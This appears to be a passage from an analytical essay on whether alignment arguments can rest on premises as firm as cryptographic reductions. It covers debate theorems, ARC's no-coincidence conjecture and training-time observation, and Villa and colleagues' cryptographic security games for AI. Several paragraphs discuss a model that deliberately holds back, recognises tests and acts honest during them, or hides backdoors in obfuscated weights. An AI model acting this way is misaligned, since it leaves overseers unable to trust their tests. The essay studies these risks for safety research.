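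No single circuit could refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the verifier can accept that circuit. A refutation needs an infinite family of circuits whose advice would have to grow too fast. Finding one is difficult because, as a commenter noticed, anyone who proved that a whole family has property P could use that proof as the advice for each circuit in it. An ARC researcher replied that one could still refute the conjecture indirectly, by showing that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying that circuit. By Naor's test, the conjecture is a poor assumption to rely on.

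Without a real reduction, a failure is also harder to diagnose. If someone breaks the stream cipher, cryptographers know which assumption failed, whereas developers whose debate-trained agent sabotages research learn only that at least one of many premises was false.

For the debate theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if Alice's average reward after training is below a known threshold, developers can tell that the conditions for success weren't met. A high reward is less informative, because a dishonest Alice could also earn one against a badly trained Bob.

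### Premises about the optimizer

A cryptographic reduction can rest on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. That problem stays the same however many people rely on it or try to solve it, so each failed attempt adds to the evidence that it is hard. Many alignment arguments rest on premises about the optimizer they are supposed to make safe. Training changes the optimizer, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so earlier tests may not show whether those premises still hold.

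Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model is holding back on purpose. If each test had an independent 1% chance of exposing this, 500 tests that found nothing would lower their estimate to about 0.07%. But if the model recognizes every test and behaves exactly as an honest model would, the estimate should stay at 10% however many tests they run.

Some alignment premises are purely mathematical and don't have this problem. An argument's stability depends only on how its conclusion follows from its subclaims. The soundness half of the debate theorem covers every strategy Alice could use, including deliberate deception, and a quantilizer's limit on harm holds whatever the agent's goals are. No model can change whether the no-coincidence conjecture is true.

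Applying these results still requires facts about a particular system, such as whether training found a good enough Bob. ARC acknowledges that someone could, in principle, obfuscate a network so well that no efficient observer could learn anything from its finished weights, as with the hidden backdoors that Christiano and colleagues studied. ARC therefore plans to observe structure as it forms during training. Its newer principle covers every training procedure, including one designed to thwart the observer, much as a cryptographic definition covers every efficient adversary. If ARC could define "mechanistic" and support the principle, it would have a premise that doesn't depend on the model's goals.

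Buhl and colleagues make their argument depend less on the model's goals in other ways. They try to determine only whether the agent is passing up reward, not whether it is scheming, and they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible. But their exploration guarantee is a claim about one trained model, so developers would have to establish it again for the next one.

### Cryptographic definitions for AI

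Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose security definitions for AI systems modeled on those in cryptography. They describe a system as one algorithm that learns a model from data and another that uses the model to turn a prompt and its context into a result. A rule, φ, determines whether a result is valid, meaning correct, useful and harmless. There are two games:

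- **Completeness.** An efficient procedure chooses a prompt and context without seeing the model. The system is p-complete if, against every such procedure, it gives a valid result with probability at least p.
- **Security.** An adversary with stated powers, such as reading the model or altering its training data, tries to cause an invalid result. Its advantage is its chance of success minus 1 − p, the failure rate that completeness already allows.

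For example, if p is 0.98 and the adversary succeeds 60% of the time, its advantage is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. The security game doesn't count trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can.

Villa and colleagues combine a "creative" system that proposes results with a "boring" one that filters them. They prove that if each system is complete and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and secure for both parts. The user gets an empty answer whenever the filter rejects a proposal, so the combination is helpful only if the creative system seldom proposes harmful results.

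One standard definition of privacy for training data conflicts with usefulness. It requires that no efficient adversary who sees the model can tell which of two items was in the data. Suppose a model is trained on pictures to tell cats from dogs. If changing any one picture has a negligible effect, then by a hybrid argument changing all of them one at a time does too, so the model would be no better than one trained with the labels swapped. The conflict disappears if the definition allows the adversary a small but not negligible advantage. With 100,000 pictures and an advantage of 0.001 for each, the hybrid argument limits the total advantage only to 100, and an advantage can't exceed 1 anyway.

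There are good reasons to think this formalism is premature. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that φ is "not implementable", so in general nobody can determine who won the game, and a false claim that a system is secure could be very hard to refute. The proposal also has no equivalent of factoring. The theorem about combined systems derives the security of the whole from the security of its parts, but it doesn't show that any part is secure.

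Completeness is also a demanding condition, because the procedure that picks the prompts can be any efficient one with access to the same sources of data. It could train a similar model, search for prompts that make that model fail, and try them on the original. A system that works well for ordinary users might therefore have a low p. Villa and colleagues define security as protection from malicious actors other than the model itself, so their definition does not cover a model that undermines its own tests.

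One reply is that cryptographers defined zero-knowledge proofs before it was clear that interesting examples existed. Researchers can also prove theorems about a rule that nobody can compute. For example, the result that efficient filters can't always catch harmful requests assumes a measure of harm that neither the chatbot nor the filter can compute. Designers can instead choose a narrower rule, such as one that forbids an agent from ever sending a user's files to an outside address. A program can check this, so researchers could play the security game today.

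Formal definitions can also expose hidden assumptions. In Controlvalve, a defense for AI agents, a language model writes rules that limit what the agents may do. Villa and colleagues point out that if the rules are too loose, the vulnerability remains for the whole task, so the defense relies on one AI system to secure another.

The reply is convincing for narrow rules that a program can check. For harmlessness in general, the definitions let us state that an adversary's advantage is at most 0.01, but nobody yet knows how to establish it.
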